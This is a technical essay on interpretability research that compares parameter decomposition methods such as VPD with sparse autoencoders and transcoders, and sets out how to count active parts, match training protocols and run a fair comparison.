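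For example, a batch of eight inputs might contain (3, 0) three times, (0, 3) three times and (3, 3) twice. The whole piece has an importance of 1 on all eight inputs, for a sum of 8. Each half has an importance of 1 on five inputs, so the two halves together sum to 10. Before averaging over the batch, the frequency penalty is 8 × log₂(1 + 8), or 25.4, for the whole piece and 2 × 5 × log₂(1 + 5), or 25.8, for the two halves. Both penalties are lower when W is kept whole.

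The result changes if the two numbers never occur together. With four inputs of (3, 0) and four of (0, 3), the summed importance is 8 whether or not the piece is split. The frequency penalty is still 25.4 for the whole piece but 2 × 4 × log₂5, or 18.6, for the halves, so splitting lowers the penalty.

| Number of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3) inputs | Importance, whole and split | Frequency, whole and split | Lower penalty |
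|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2 | 8 and 10 | 25.4 and 25.8 | Whole |
| 4, 4, 0 | 8 and 8 | 25.4 and 18.6 | Split |
| 4, 3, 1 | 8 and 9 | 25.4 and 22.2 | Split, narrowly |

In the last batch, the importance penalty is lower for the whole piece and the frequency penalty is lower for the split. With VPD's coefficients of 0.0002 and 0.0001, the combined penalty is about 3% lower for the split, but this depends on the size of the batch. With a thousand times as many inputs in the same proportions, the frequency penalty is about 103,700 for the whole piece and 109,300 for the split, so both penalties are lower when W is kept whole.

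The example stipulates that the dictionary has the same two latents in every batch. An SAE trained on the first batch might add a third latent along the diagonal, because with directions of length 1, representing (3, 3) with two latents gives a sparsity penalty of 3 + 3 = 6, while the diagonal latent would give only 4.2. Either way, a dictionary of W's inputs depends only on which activations occur, not on W. Replacing W with the identity matrix could leave the dictionary unchanged, but the weights would no longer fit into a single rank-one piece.

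Bushnaq and colleagues give a larger example where inputs never occur together. Their theoretical network fits 64 small circuits into layers 21 neurons wide and uses one circuit at a time. Each circuit is a rank-one matrix. The circuits form groups of eight that share their input or output neurons, so the eight matrices in a group add up to another rank-one matrix. The importance penalty alone does not favor 64 pieces over 8, but the frequency penalty does.

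### One feature read by several matrices

There can also be more pieces of weight than latents. Suppose an SAE on the residual stream has a latent for people's names, and both the key matrix and the value matrix of the next attention layer read its direction. The SAE then has one part for names, while VPD has at least two. Removing the latent changes both how much later tokens attend to the name and what they copy from it, but removing the piece of the key matrix changes only the attention. Removing "the name part" is therefore a different experiment under each explanation.

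The number of parts also depends on whether a method can join pieces across matrices. Braun and colleagues tested this with a version of their x + ReLU(x) model whose 50 neurons are spread over two successive MLPs. APD mostly found components that covered one feature's weights in both MLPs, but more components mixed two features than in the single-MLP version.

VPD can only join its rank-one pieces afterwards, by grouping those that are important at the same token position. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail to group pieces that work together across positions, such as the query and key pieces of an induction head.

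*Weights Read and Write Features* defines two direct measures of how a latent and a piece of weight are related. The write effect applies to latents after the matrix and is the change in a latent's activation when one removes the piece. The read effect applies to latents before the matrix and is the change in the piece's importance when one removes the latent. The paper's decomposition of a single GPT-2 small matrix has 24,576 latents and as many pieces, which makes about 600 million pairs. Measuring every pair at every training step would take far too much compute, so ASPD ties each piece to one latent from the start.

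### What researchers mean by "feature"

The word "feature" adds to the confusion because papers use it for the contents of both kinds of explanation. Braun and colleagues find problems with three definitions of it. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat OR car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people can interpret, which leaves out concepts that nobody understands yet. The third counts any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which is somewhat circular because it defines the contents of one network by those of another.

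Braun and colleagues suggest a fourth definition, under which features are the properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. They expect a good decomposition to find separate mechanisms for "cat" and "car", unless the network has a mechanism dedicated to "cat OR car".

A difficulty with this definition is that the features depend on the data and the penalties as well as on the network. Suppose the two-by-two matrix's first input number is the strength of "cat" and its second is the strength of "car". If cats and cars never appear together, VPD's penalties favour two pieces, which gives the features "cat" and "car". If they appear together in a quarter of the inputs, the penalties favour one piece, and the property that activates it is "cat OR car". The network's weights are the same in both cases, and so is its machinery.

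Joshi and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a feature as any subspace of a representation and leaving its meaning for researchers to test. This definition is clear but very broad. Under it, the "cat" axis is a feature in every batch, and so are countless directions nobody would care about.

Latents and parameter components need different kinds of label. When a layer applies one linear map to all its inputs, a transcoder could describe the map with ever narrower latents, while APD's losses favour a single component. Braun and colleagues conclude that components are better seen as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" than as properties of the input. In the example above, "cat" is a reasonable label for a latent, but the undivided piece of W needs a label like "adds the strengths of cat and car".

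### Whether an explanation should have the network's own form

Bushnaq and colleagues also object to activation-level methods more generally. These methods fit simple functions to the steps between a network's activations, but these functions have a different form from the network's own layers, so the explanation is hard to relate to the weights and nonlinearities that do the computing. As a result, they argue, a researcher who wants to change the model's behaviour does not know which weights to edit, and one who wants to predict its behaviour on a different kind of text may be relying on functions that matched the network only on the original texts.

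*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) similarly argues that activation-level methods let researchers ask "what fired and what did it do?" about a given input, but don't provide a standard way to divide the model itself into reusable mechanisms.

The argument is somewhat convincing, but VPD only partly keeps the network's form. It relies on a separate transformer to predict which pieces matter on each input, and its masks only partly prevent this transformer from doing the model's computation.

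VPD also keeps the original nonlinearities without explaining them, so a list of important pieces doesn't show how those pieces combine inside an MLP neuron. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues call their accounts of the model's behaviour incomplete.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain that sparse dictionaries keep the description of the activations short, as a list of active latents and their strengths. VPD instead keeps the description of the weights in use short. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede that VPD's version is only a proxy for that. An explanation in terms of the network's weights is therefore not automatically simpler or more useful.

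### Is a transcoder already a parameter decomposition?

*Weights Read and Write Features* challenges the distinction between activation-level and parameter-level methods by arguing that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition. If that is right, a team could compare the two as versions of the same thing.

The derivation takes only a few steps. Leaving out the offsets, a transcoder with read directions v₁, v₂, … and write directions u₁, u₂, … computes

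TC(x) = ReLU(v₁ · x) u₁ + ReLU(v₂ · x) u₂ + …

One can replace ReLU(v · x) with g × (v · x), where g is 1 if v · x is positive and 0 if not:

TC(x) = g₁ (v₁ · x) u₁ + g₂ (v₂ · x) u₂ + …

Since (v · x) u is the rank-one matrix uvᵀ times x, each latent is a rank-one piece with a switch g, which plays the role of causal importance. In a transcoder, a piece's read direction also determines when it is on. ASPD is more general because it learns the switch and the read direction separately.

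The algebra is correct, but it does not show that the pieces are parts of the network's weights. For example, if the only inputs are (3, 0) and (0, 3), a transcoder with two latents can match W from the earlier example perfectly with one active latent per input. The first latent reads (1, −1), the second reads (−1, 1), and both write (1, 0). On (3, 0), the first latent has the value 3 and ReLU turns the second's −3 into zero, so the output is (3, 0). On (0, 3), only the second latent is active, and the output is again (3, 0).

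The first piece is the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), and the second is the matrix with rows (−1, 1) and (0, 0). They sum to the zero matrix. A transcoder whose latents read (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have pieces that sum to W, but the reconstruction loss gives no reason to prefer it, because both transcoders have zero error and the same latent activations.

The difference shows up once one does anything other than reproduce W on those two inputs:

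| Test | Correct result | Result with pieces that sum to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Run the transcoder on (3, 3) | (6, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Leave the unneeded second piece switched on for (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Subtract the first piece from W, then run (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (6, 0) |

The first row shows the failure on new inputs that Bushnaq and colleagues warn about. The second breaks VPD's requirement that unneeded pieces make no difference in any combination. In the third, an edit aimed at one input doubles the output on the other. An actual transcoder could do far better, but its training loss does not rule out such cases.

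The mapping also covers only a single weight matrix. An ordinary transcoder replaces an entire MLP, which has two matrices with a nonlinearity between them, so there is no single W for its pieces to sum to. *Weights Read and Write Features* therefore trains its version, the PD Transcoder, on one matrix at a time. The derivation leaves out the offsets too. A latent with an offset of −1 writes one unit less than its rank-one piece would, because the offset is not part of the piece.

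Whether a transcoder is a parameter decomposition therefore depends on the definition. Braun and colleagues require the parts to sum to the network's weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* requires only rank-one pieces and switches that together represent what W computes, and by that standard a transcoder trained on W qualifies. This looser usage has some precedent, since *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* lists Local Loss Landscape Decomposition as a parameter-level method, although it reconstructs gradients, not weights.

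The looser definition matters for *Weights Read and Write Features* because the standard form of PD Transcoder trains without the loss that makes the pieces sum to W. Adding this loss, or one for random removals, generally made the results worse on many of the paper's measures. ASPD also omits both losses, and *Weights Read and Write Features* tests by experiment whether subtracting ASPD's pieces from the weights has the intended effects. The one-sentence claim for an ASPD piece should therefore be "this rank-one map helps reproduce the matrix's output here". The stronger claim, that the piece is a part of the weights that the network needs, requires separate evidence.

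## Count the parts on a common scale

Researchers usually compare sparse explanations by plotting L0 against CE degradation. L0 is the average number of parts active at one token position, and CE degradation is the rise in the model's cross-entropy loss when the explanation replaces the model's own computation. An explanation that reaches the same loss with fewer active parts looks simpler. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this argument requires the parts to contain similar amounts of computational machinery, but the parts of transcoders and VPD contain different amounts.

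Suppose three explanations of the same four-layer model each have 32 active parts in the first layer. A PLT's 32 latents help reconstruct the output of one MLP, while a CLT's 32 latents help reconstruct the outputs of all four. In VPD, each subcomponent belongs to only one of the MLP's two matrices, so "32 active parts" could mean 32 in each matrix or 32 in total.

### Three counts of active parts

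To check that their result did not depend on the unit, Bushnaq and colleagues counted in three ways:

- **Active parts per module.** A module is one layer's set of transcoder latents or, for VPD, one weight matrix.
- **Active parts per MLP reconstruction.** This is the number of parts that contribute to the output of one MLP. For VPD it covers both matrices, and for a CLT it includes latents from earlier layers that write to this one.
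- **Total active parameters.** This is how many numbers the active parts contain.

A part's size, not counting biases, depends on the model's widths, which are 768 for the residual stream and 3,072 for the MLP's neurons. A PLT latent has 768 numbers for the direction it reads and 768 for the direction it writes, or 1,536 in total. A CLT latent in the first of four layers has one read direction and four write directions, or 3,840 numbers in total. A VPD subcomponent of either MLP matrix has 768 numbers on one side and 3,072 on the other, also 3,840 in total. The table applies this arithmetic to explanations with 16 active parts per module, so its entries are calculations rather than experimental results.

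| | PLT | CLT | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per module | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Active parts per MLP reconstruction | 16 | 40 on average | 32 |
| Active parameters per MLP layer | 24,576 | 43,008 on average | 122,880 |

The CLT averages 40 latents per MLP output because 16 write to the first MLP's output, 32 to the second, 48 to the third and 64 to the fourth. Its latents are smaller in later layers because they have fewer layers left to write to. Although the three explanations use the same number of parts per module, VPD uses fewer parts per reconstruction than the CLT but nearly three times as many parameters.

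This arithmetic fits Bushnaq and colleagues' description of their count, in which a subcomponent has more parameters than a PLT latent and a CLT latent has several write directions. They also describe a CLT latent as writing to every layer, which is strictly true only of latents in the first layer. Counting four write directions for every CLT latent would raise the CLT's figure from 43,008 to 61,440, still half of VPD's.

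In the experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders layer by layer and replaced all four MLPs at once. At a given sparsity, VPD had lower CE degradation than either kind of transcoder under all three ways of counting. Counting parameters is the least favorable to VPD, because 16 PLT latents have as many parameters as only 6.4 subcomponents per MLP, or about three per matrix. So the choice of unit does not explain VPD's lead, but the training objective might, since VPD trains on the model's final output and these transcoders did not. The lead disappears when all the methods train on the same objective.

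VPD's L0 also depends on the causal-importance threshold above which a subcomponent counts as active. When VPD replaces all 24 matrices, keeping only the subcomponents above a threshold of zero gives a loss of 2.94, and raising the threshold to 0.5 gives 3.02. A team can therefore get several points on the plot from one VPD run, whereas each value of k for a transcoder takes a separate training run. Since the transcoders cover only the MLPs, the team should also exclude VPD's attention subcomponents, which are counted in the total of 205 active per position.

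### What the counts leave out

All three counts cover only the active parts. Anyone using an explanation on more than one input also needs the dictionary, which is the full list of parts. A PLT with 32,000 latents contains about 49 million numbers, roughly ten times as many as the MLP it replaces. VPD starts with 6,656 subcomponents for the two matrices of an MLP, or about 26 million numbers, although only about a quarter of its subcomponents across the whole model stay in use. Because the counts leave out the dictionary's size, adding many narrow latents can improve a transcoder's score.

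The counts also leave out most of the parameters used to determine which parts are active. A transcoder uses its latents' read directions for this, and the parameter count includes those of the active latents. VPD uses a separate transformer with about 540 million weights, which none of the counts include. With 16 active subcomponents per matrix, the four MLPs have 491,520 active parameters in total, less than a thousandth of the number in that transformer.

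Whether the transformer should count as part of the explanation depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher can report which subcomponents the model needed on a particular text by listing them, and anyone can check the list by running the model with the other subcomponents removed. But predicting which subcomponents the model will need on a new text requires running the transformer, so the transformer should count for that purpose.

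Another omission also favours VPD. The counts do not include the MLP's 3,072 neurons, which VPD keeps and a transcoder replaces.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

One way to put unlike parts on a common scale is to measure them in bits. According to the minimum description length principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of it. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this to SAEs by imagining that someone wants to send a model's activations to a friend, who must be able to rebuild them to within some tolerance. The sender transmits the SAE's decoder once. For each activation, the sender then transmits which latents are active and how strongly. With L0 active latents out of D, and B bits for each strength, this takes at most about

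L0 × (B + log₂D) bits.

For one SAE on a layer of GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. (The comparison flatters the SAE somewhat, because it captures only 93% of the variance.)

A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would need one active latent. But naming that latent takes about 1,999 bits, so the formula gives 2,006 bits in total. The paper's figure is 13,993, apparently because it multiplies 7 by 1,999 where the formula adds them. Either way, the explanation with the lowest possible L0 has a longer description than the SAE with 65 active latents.

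The same conflict between L0 and description length can arise with just two properties. Suppose each is present half the time, independently of the other. An SAE with one latent per property has an L0 of 1, and sending which latents are active takes 2 bits. If the SAE instead has one latent for "both", one for "only the first" and one for "only the second", its L0 falls to 0.75. But each latent is then active a quarter of the time and takes 0.81 bits to encode separately, so the description grows to 2.43 bits. If the two properties always occurred together, a single latent for "both" would be enough, and the description would shrink from 2 bits to 1.

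Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. They compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest had latents that resembled whole digits from the data, and the least sparse had latents for tiny fragments. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, with latents for pen strokes that several digits share. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise measures how concise an SAE explanation is by the number of bits needed to describe the latents.

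Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use description length to compare parts of different kinds, which is closer to the problem of comparing transcoders with VPD. They wanted to know whether SAE latents, which are single directions, describe a vision model's activations better or worse than blocks of several directions that switch on together. Their measure has four terms:

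- the bits needed to say which parts are active
- the bits for the values those parts take
- the bits for the leftover error, up to a fixed tolerance
- the bits for the dictionary, divided by the number of tokens it serves

Blocks save bits mainly on the first term. For example, choosing 16 latents out of 4,000 takes about 147 bits, while choosing 4 blocks out of 1,000, with four directions in each block, takes about 35.

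To set the tolerance, Fel and colleagues degraded the activations until the model's performance on other tasks suffered. Classification hardly changed while the activations kept about 80% of their variance, but estimating depth in an image required about 90%. At the 80% level, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four directions did best. The researchers were testing their own method and measured only descriptions of activations, but their measure includes the dictionary and the leftover error, which the three counts of active parts leave out.

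The dictionary matters less when its bits are spread over more tokens. At 8 bits per number, a PLT with 32,000 latents takes about 393 million bits. That is 0.8 bits per token over the 500 million tokens that Bushnaq and colleagues used to train their transcoders, but 768,000 bits per token over a single text of 512 tokens. Even a dictionary that adds few bits per token may be hard to understand, because somebody has to work out what each latent means, however often it is used.

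### Activations, weights and computation

Before applying such a measure to both transcoders and VPD, a team would have to decide whether to describe the activations, the weights in use or the computation itself.

These three descriptions can differ greatly in length. Take a layer that copies its input unchanged. One word, "copy", describes the computation. Describing the layer's 768 × 768 matrix takes 768 rank-one pieces, or about 1.2 million numbers, if an input uses all its dimensions. Describing the activation passing through the layer might take three latents or three hundred, regardless of what the layer does.

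Existing complexity measures would also give this layer different scores. APD adds up the ranks of the matrices in the active components, so it would give the layer the highest complexity possible for a matrix of its size. Braun and colleagues contrast this with circuit discovery, which looks for a small part of a network sufficient for some task and measures its complexity in nodes or edges. In a graph with one node per layer, the copying layer would count as a single node.

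Even for a description of the weights, the length depends on what the recipient already has. When Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into components, they minimise a description length based on two imaginary recipients. One receives explanations for an entire dataset and gets the dictionary at the start, so the sender needs only enough bits to name each active component. The other receives the explanation for one token position and has no dictionary, so the sender must transmit the active matrices themselves. Naming VPD's 205 active subcomponents, out of 9,972 in use, takes about 2,700 bits. Sending their matrices takes between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, depending on how many belong to the MLPs.

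Some parameters may also take more storage than others. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that rounding errors in a frequently used subcomponent affect more tokens, so its parameters need to be stored more precisely. If the damage grows with the square of the error, each parameter in a subcomponent used 1,000 times as often takes about five more bits. A parameter count ignores this difference.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Nonlinearities are part of the difficulty, because several active subcomponents can feed the same neuron, and the neuron's response to their sum is not generally the sum of its responses to each. Their early tests suggest that these interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but they consider the evidence far from definitive.

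### When to call a winner

Until someone finds a better measure, a team should report all three counts of active parts, along with the size of the dictionary and of any separate network that selects the active parts. It should compare the methods at the same CE degradation and call one better only if it wins on every count. In the example with 16 active parts per module, VPD does better than the CLT on parts per reconstruction but worse on parameters, so a team could make either method look better by reporting only one count.

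By this rule, VPD does better than transcoders trained layer by layer (PLTs) on active parts, but not overall, because its importance transformer alone is more than twice as large as four PLTs with 32,000 latents each. When the counts rank the methods differently, the team should say so and explain which count matters for its purpose. For example, someone labeling the active parts by hand will probably care more about how many there are than about how many numbers each contains.

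## Match the training and the way parts are substituted

A comparison that counts parts fairly can still be unfair if the explanations were trained for different goals. VPD's lead on active parts may reflect such a difference. VPD was trained on the model's final output, which also determines CE degradation, while the transcoders were trained on the outputs of individual MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues concede this was arguably somewhat unfair to the transcoders, and they ran a second experiment in which every method was trained on the final output.

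### Layerwise and end-to-end training

Researchers usually train transcoders layerwise, as Dunefsky and colleagues did, with a loss that leaves out the rest of the model. End-to-end training instead puts the explanation into the model, runs the model to its last layer and penalises the KL divergence from the original prediction.

The two goals can lead to different latents. Suppose an MLP writes (3, 1), and later layers use only the second number, which determines which of two tokens the model predicts. A transcoder that can reproduce only one of the numbers has a squared error of 1 if it writes (3, 0) and 9 if it writes (0, 1). Layerwise training therefore favours (3, 0), even though this drops the number that later layers use, while end-to-end training favours (0, 1) because it leaves the prediction unchanged.

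Layerwise training can therefore use latents to represent activity that has no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some of this activity is only interference from superposition, which an explanation need not reproduce. End-to-end training doesn't penalize mismatches in the intermediate activations, so an explanation can produce the right output through a different computation from the network's.

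Bushnaq and colleagues checked this for VPD by training a version with an extra loss on the intermediate activations. Under random masks, that version's mean squared error on those activations was 0.33, against 0.41 for ordinary VPD, so ordinary VPD reproduces them almost as well without being trained to. But its error rises to 0.85 for the sparse explanation that a researcher would read, which uses the importance values themselves as masks.

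### Three substitution protocols

A team that replaces several MLPs at once also has to decide what each transcoder should read. Bushnaq and colleagues compare three protocols:

- **Clean-input.** Each transcoder reads the residual stream as the original model computes it.
- **Error-propagating.** Each transcoder reads the stream that the earlier transcoders have already changed, including their errors.
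- **Single-layer.** One transcoder replaces one MLP, and the rest of the model stays as it was. The score is the average over the layers.

A very small model shows why the choice matters. Its residual stream is a single number that starts at 1, and each of its two MLPs adds the stream's current value to the stream, which goes from 1 to 2 to 4. Suppose sparsity keeps the first transcoder from copying its MLP exactly, so that it adds 0.8 instead of 1. The second transcoder multiplies its input by a fixed factor and adds the result to the stream. Training sets this factor so that the final value is 4.

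With errors propagating, the second transcoder receives 1.8 and must add 2.2, so the factor is about 1.22. With clean inputs, it receives 2 and must still add 2.2, so the factor is 1.1. If it is trained alone in an otherwise intact model, it receives 2 and must add 2, so the factor is 1. The table gives the final value for each version under each protocol. In the single-layer column, only the second MLP is replaced.

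| Training of the second transcoder | Factor | Error-propagating | Clean-input | Single-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-propagating | 1.22 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.44 |
| Clean-input | 1.10 | 3.78 | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| Single-layer | 1.00 | 3.60 | 3.80 | 4.00 |

Only the version in the last row matches the second MLP. The other two also correct for the first transcoder's error. They give the right answer under the protocol they were trained for, but the correction causes an error in the single-layer test.

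If both transcoders copied their MLPs exactly, the result would be 4 in every column. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expect a perfectly faithful explanation to score about the same under all three protocols. But a transcoder that ignores its input and always outputs the same vector also gets identical scores with clean inputs and with propagated errors, however badly it predicts, so stable scores are evidence of faithfulness only if the loss is also low.

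### What happened when every method trained on the final output

Bushnaq and colleagues trained PLTs and CLTs end to end with k set to 8, 16 and 32. They trained one set with clean inputs and another with errors propagating. They also trained PLTs one layer at a time, still using the KL divergence of the final output as the loss. They tested every version under all three protocols. The table gives the CE degradation they report for PLTs and for VPD. A subcomponent counts as active if its importance is above zero.

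| Explanation | Under its training protocol | Under another protocol |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs, clean-input training | 0.18 at best (k = 32) | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| PLTs, error-propagating training | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean-input) |
| PLTs, single-layer training | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four MLPs replaced) |
| VPD | No single training protocol | 0.32 to 0.42 (all three) |

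CLTs followed the same pattern as PLTs. Bushnaq and colleagues say in the text that a mismatch made the transcoders' CE degradation 3 to 20 times as large, but in a figure caption they give the range as 5 to 20 times.

A rise in loss of 0.18 lowers the typical probability of the right token from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 18, and a rise of 0.42 lowers it to about 1 in 23. A rise of 2.9 to 3.5 lowers it to between 1 in 270 and 1 in 500, so an explanation that raises the loss this much describes very little of what the model does.

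However, the best transcoder did at least as well as VPD in every case when tested under the protocol it was trained with. Bushnaq and colleagues report 0.23 for a clean-input PLT with 16 active latents and 0.42 for VPD. They plot these results only against the number of active parts per module. Counting active parts per MLP, or counting active parameters, would favour the PLTs even more.

A team that will always run the explanation in one fixed way can train a transcoder for that setting and get a lower loss than VPD's. If the team needs to replace sometimes one layer and sometimes four, it would do better with VPD, or with PLTs trained one layer at a time if a loss of 0.56 to 0.99 is acceptable.

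### Do the transcoders compensate for each other's errors?

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that jointly trained transcoders learn to correct for each other's errors, like the factors of 1.22 and 1.1 in the small model, as well as to imitate their own MLPs. They regard VPD's higher loss as expected because VPD doesn't learn such corrections.

The PLTs trained one layer at a time support this interpretation. They had no other transcoder's errors to correct during training, and they were the most robust of the activation-level explanations. If this interpretation is right, the extreme brittleness comes from training several transcoders jointly and isn't a property of transcoders in general.

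Another possible reason clean-input transcoders fail when errors propagate is that their encoders were trained only on the original model's activations, so a stream that contains errors may activate the wrong latents. This would be a weakness of the transcoders, but not compensation.

The single-layer test can separate the two explanations. In it, a clean-input transcoder receives the same activations as in training, and the only change is that the other transcoders' errors are gone. If its loss is higher than that of a PLT trained alone, unfamiliar inputs cannot be the reason. Bushnaq and colleagues ran this test and report that the PLTs trained alone did best, which fits compensation. They give single-layer figures only for those PLTs and for VPD, so their text doesn't show how large the effect was.

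Another, less flattering explanation for VPD's stability is its training. For each token position, VPD training draws a number from 1 to 24, picks that many of the model's 24 matrices at random, and masks only those. VPD is therefore trained on an enormous variety of partial replacements, while each transcoder is trained on only one. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this variety covers patterns resembling both protocols that replace all the MLPs. They also found with VPD's predecessor, SPD, that masking all matrices together in some runs and one at a time in others worked better than using either method alone.

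VPD's training only loosely resembles the test. At a given position, this sampling rule masks exactly the eight MLP matrices about once in 18 million draws, and the draws differ between positions. VPD therefore almost never trained on the pattern used in the test, so its stable scores show some ability to generalise. But the transcoders' training had no comparable variety to generalise from.

Bushnaq and colleagues think a more fundamental cause is that VPD runs the original network's own weights and nonlinearities, so what remains after masking is still part of the original computation. Their experiment can't separate this from the effect of varied training, but two further runs could. The first would train transcoders on a random mixture of protocols, replacing a different subset of MLPs each time. If the transcoders became stable, the variety of training would explain much of VPD's advantage.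 The second would train VPD with a single fixed pattern of masked matrices. Stable results there would suggest that much of the advantage comes from using the original weights.

The third difference is how each method chooses its active parts. In the error-propagating protocol, a transcoder uses the changed stream both to select latents and to compute their strengths. During training, VPD's importance network selects subcomponents using the original model's activations, so errors in earlier layers can't affect the selection. If the test worked the same way, VPD was less exposed to those errors than the transcoders were.

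### Unequal training data and information

VPD was also trained on about 26 times as many tokens as each transcoder in the comparison, about 13.1 billion versus 500 million. The model they explain was trained on about 52 billion.

VPD may need more data, since its importance network is so large. But Bushnaq and colleagues list the two budgets without explaining the difference. They also used one learning rate for all the transcoders but tuned VPD's settings throughout the project. They published links to the training logs, which should show whether the transcoders were still improving when training stopped.

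The transcoders' lead under matched protocols is more impressive because they were trained on less data. More data might well increase that lead, but it is less clear that it would make them less brittle, because a transcoder that fits its own protocol more closely may also fit the other transcoders' errors more closely.

The difference in information is just as large. A PLT's encoder takes in 768 numbers, which are the input to one MLP at one token position. VPD's importance network takes in 27,648 numbers at each position, from every layer, and can also use later positions. Its estimate of which subcomponents the first layer needs can therefore depend on activations in the last layer, where the original model has nearly finished computing its prediction.

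In principle, such a network could pass the answer to the masked model through its choice of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues know from experience that this can happen. They leave reconstruction under the importance masks out of the training loss because, they say, including it makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial to achieve, and this would not mean the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation.

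This choice also puts VPD at a disadvantage. The test keeps every subcomponent with an importance above zero and removes the rest, but VPD was never trained specifically to do well with those masks. Each transcoder, however, was tested at least once in the form it was trained in.

These observations concern the experiment's design and don't show that the result would change. The information gap would be fairly easy to test by giving the importance network only the activations at the same layer and position. SPD used a very small network for each subcomponent, so a more restricted version of VPD should be possible. If the loss rose sharply with this restriction, some of VPD's performance would depend on information that a transcoder doesn't get.

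### How VPD performs under different masks

VPD's own loss depends heavily on which masks a researcher chooses. Bushnaq and colleagues report the following results with all 24 matrices replaced and the remainder Δ left out:

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
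| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows when the original model had the same loss during its own training, as a percentage of its 100,000 training steps. A value of 11.8% means that the sparse explanation predicts text about as well as the model did after 11,800 steps. The measure is very sensitive to small changes in loss near the end of training, when the loss falls slowly. Here, a rise of only 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to losing almost 18% of the training compute.

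Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with the 10% recovered by an SAE that had 16 million latents and replaced one layer of GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model. They consider VPD's 8% to 27% favourable because VPD replaces the whole model, but they caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

The upper end of VPD's range, however, comes from random masks, which leave the unneeded subcomponents at half strength on average. The model still has much of what the explanation leaves out, so this result doesn't test a sparse explanation. Masks that remove the unneeded subcomponents completely give a fairer comparison, and they recover 8% to 12%. This is about the same as the SAE's result, although VPD explains a whole small model and the SAE explains one layer of a very large one.

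Adversarial masks are a harsher test, even though all 128 texts in a batch share the same ones. The more steps the search takes, the more damage it does:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than this uniform model, because it gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues report in the web version of their paper that setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives a KL divergence of about 67.2.

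After 20 steps, by contrast, the masked model's text makes some sense. VPD's training partly explains this pattern, because its adversary takes only three steps per batch. At the end of training, the KL divergence was 0.24 under random masks and 0.57 under that adversary. It reached 0.93 under a new adversary in the final evaluation.

These results show how closely VPD meets its own standard, which is that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination. They can't be used to compare VPD with transcoders, because the adversary works by weakening subcomponents, which transcoders don't have. A rough equivalent for a BatchTopK transcoder would let an adversary restore any encoder outputs that fell below the cutoff. The transcoder would pass only if restoring them did as little harm as removing VPD's unneeded subcomponents is supposed to do.

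### Two VPD figures that do not fit together

When VPD replaces all 24 matrices and keeps only the subcomponents with importance above zero, the loss rises by 0.23. In the comparison with transcoders, VPD uses the same threshold but replaces only the MLPs, and the loss rises by 0.32 to 0.42, although one would expect the smaller replacement to raise it less.

The single-layer result is odd for a similar reason. The PLTs that were trained alone raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced one MLP and by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced four, roughly as expected if their errors added up. But VPD raised the loss by about as much when it replaced one MLP, averaged over the layers, as when it replaced all four.

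Bushnaq and colleagues do not explain either difference where they report these figures. The simplest possibility is that the two evaluations used different text, different code or different versions of the decomposition. Another is that errors in VPD's masked matrices partly cancel, so that masking more of them does less harm. This cancellation would be a form of compensation, and it would make VPD's similar scores across the protocols weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem.

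A team could test this by masking 2, 8 and then all 24 matrices with the same text and code. Until someone does, the 0.23 should not appear next to the transcoders' scores, even though it makes VPD look better.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Train every explanation on the same objective. If one method normally trains layerwise, report that version as well.
2. State which protocol each explanation trained with, and test each one under all three at the same number of active parts.
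3. Include a transcoder that trained on a random mixture of protocols.
4. Give each method the same number of training tokens, or publish learning curves that show each had stopped improving. Spend similar effort on tuning.
5. List what each method reads when it selects its active parts, and whether those activations come from the original model or the changed one. Run at least one version of VPD whose importance network reads only what a transcoder's encoder reads.
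6. Replace the same matrices in every method and measure the loss on the same text. Include the original model and a model with its MLP outputs set to zero as reference points.
7. Report the loss for the sparse explanation that people will read. Give losses under random or full-strength masks separately.
8. For adversarial tests, give the number and size of the steps and the number of texts that share one set of masks.

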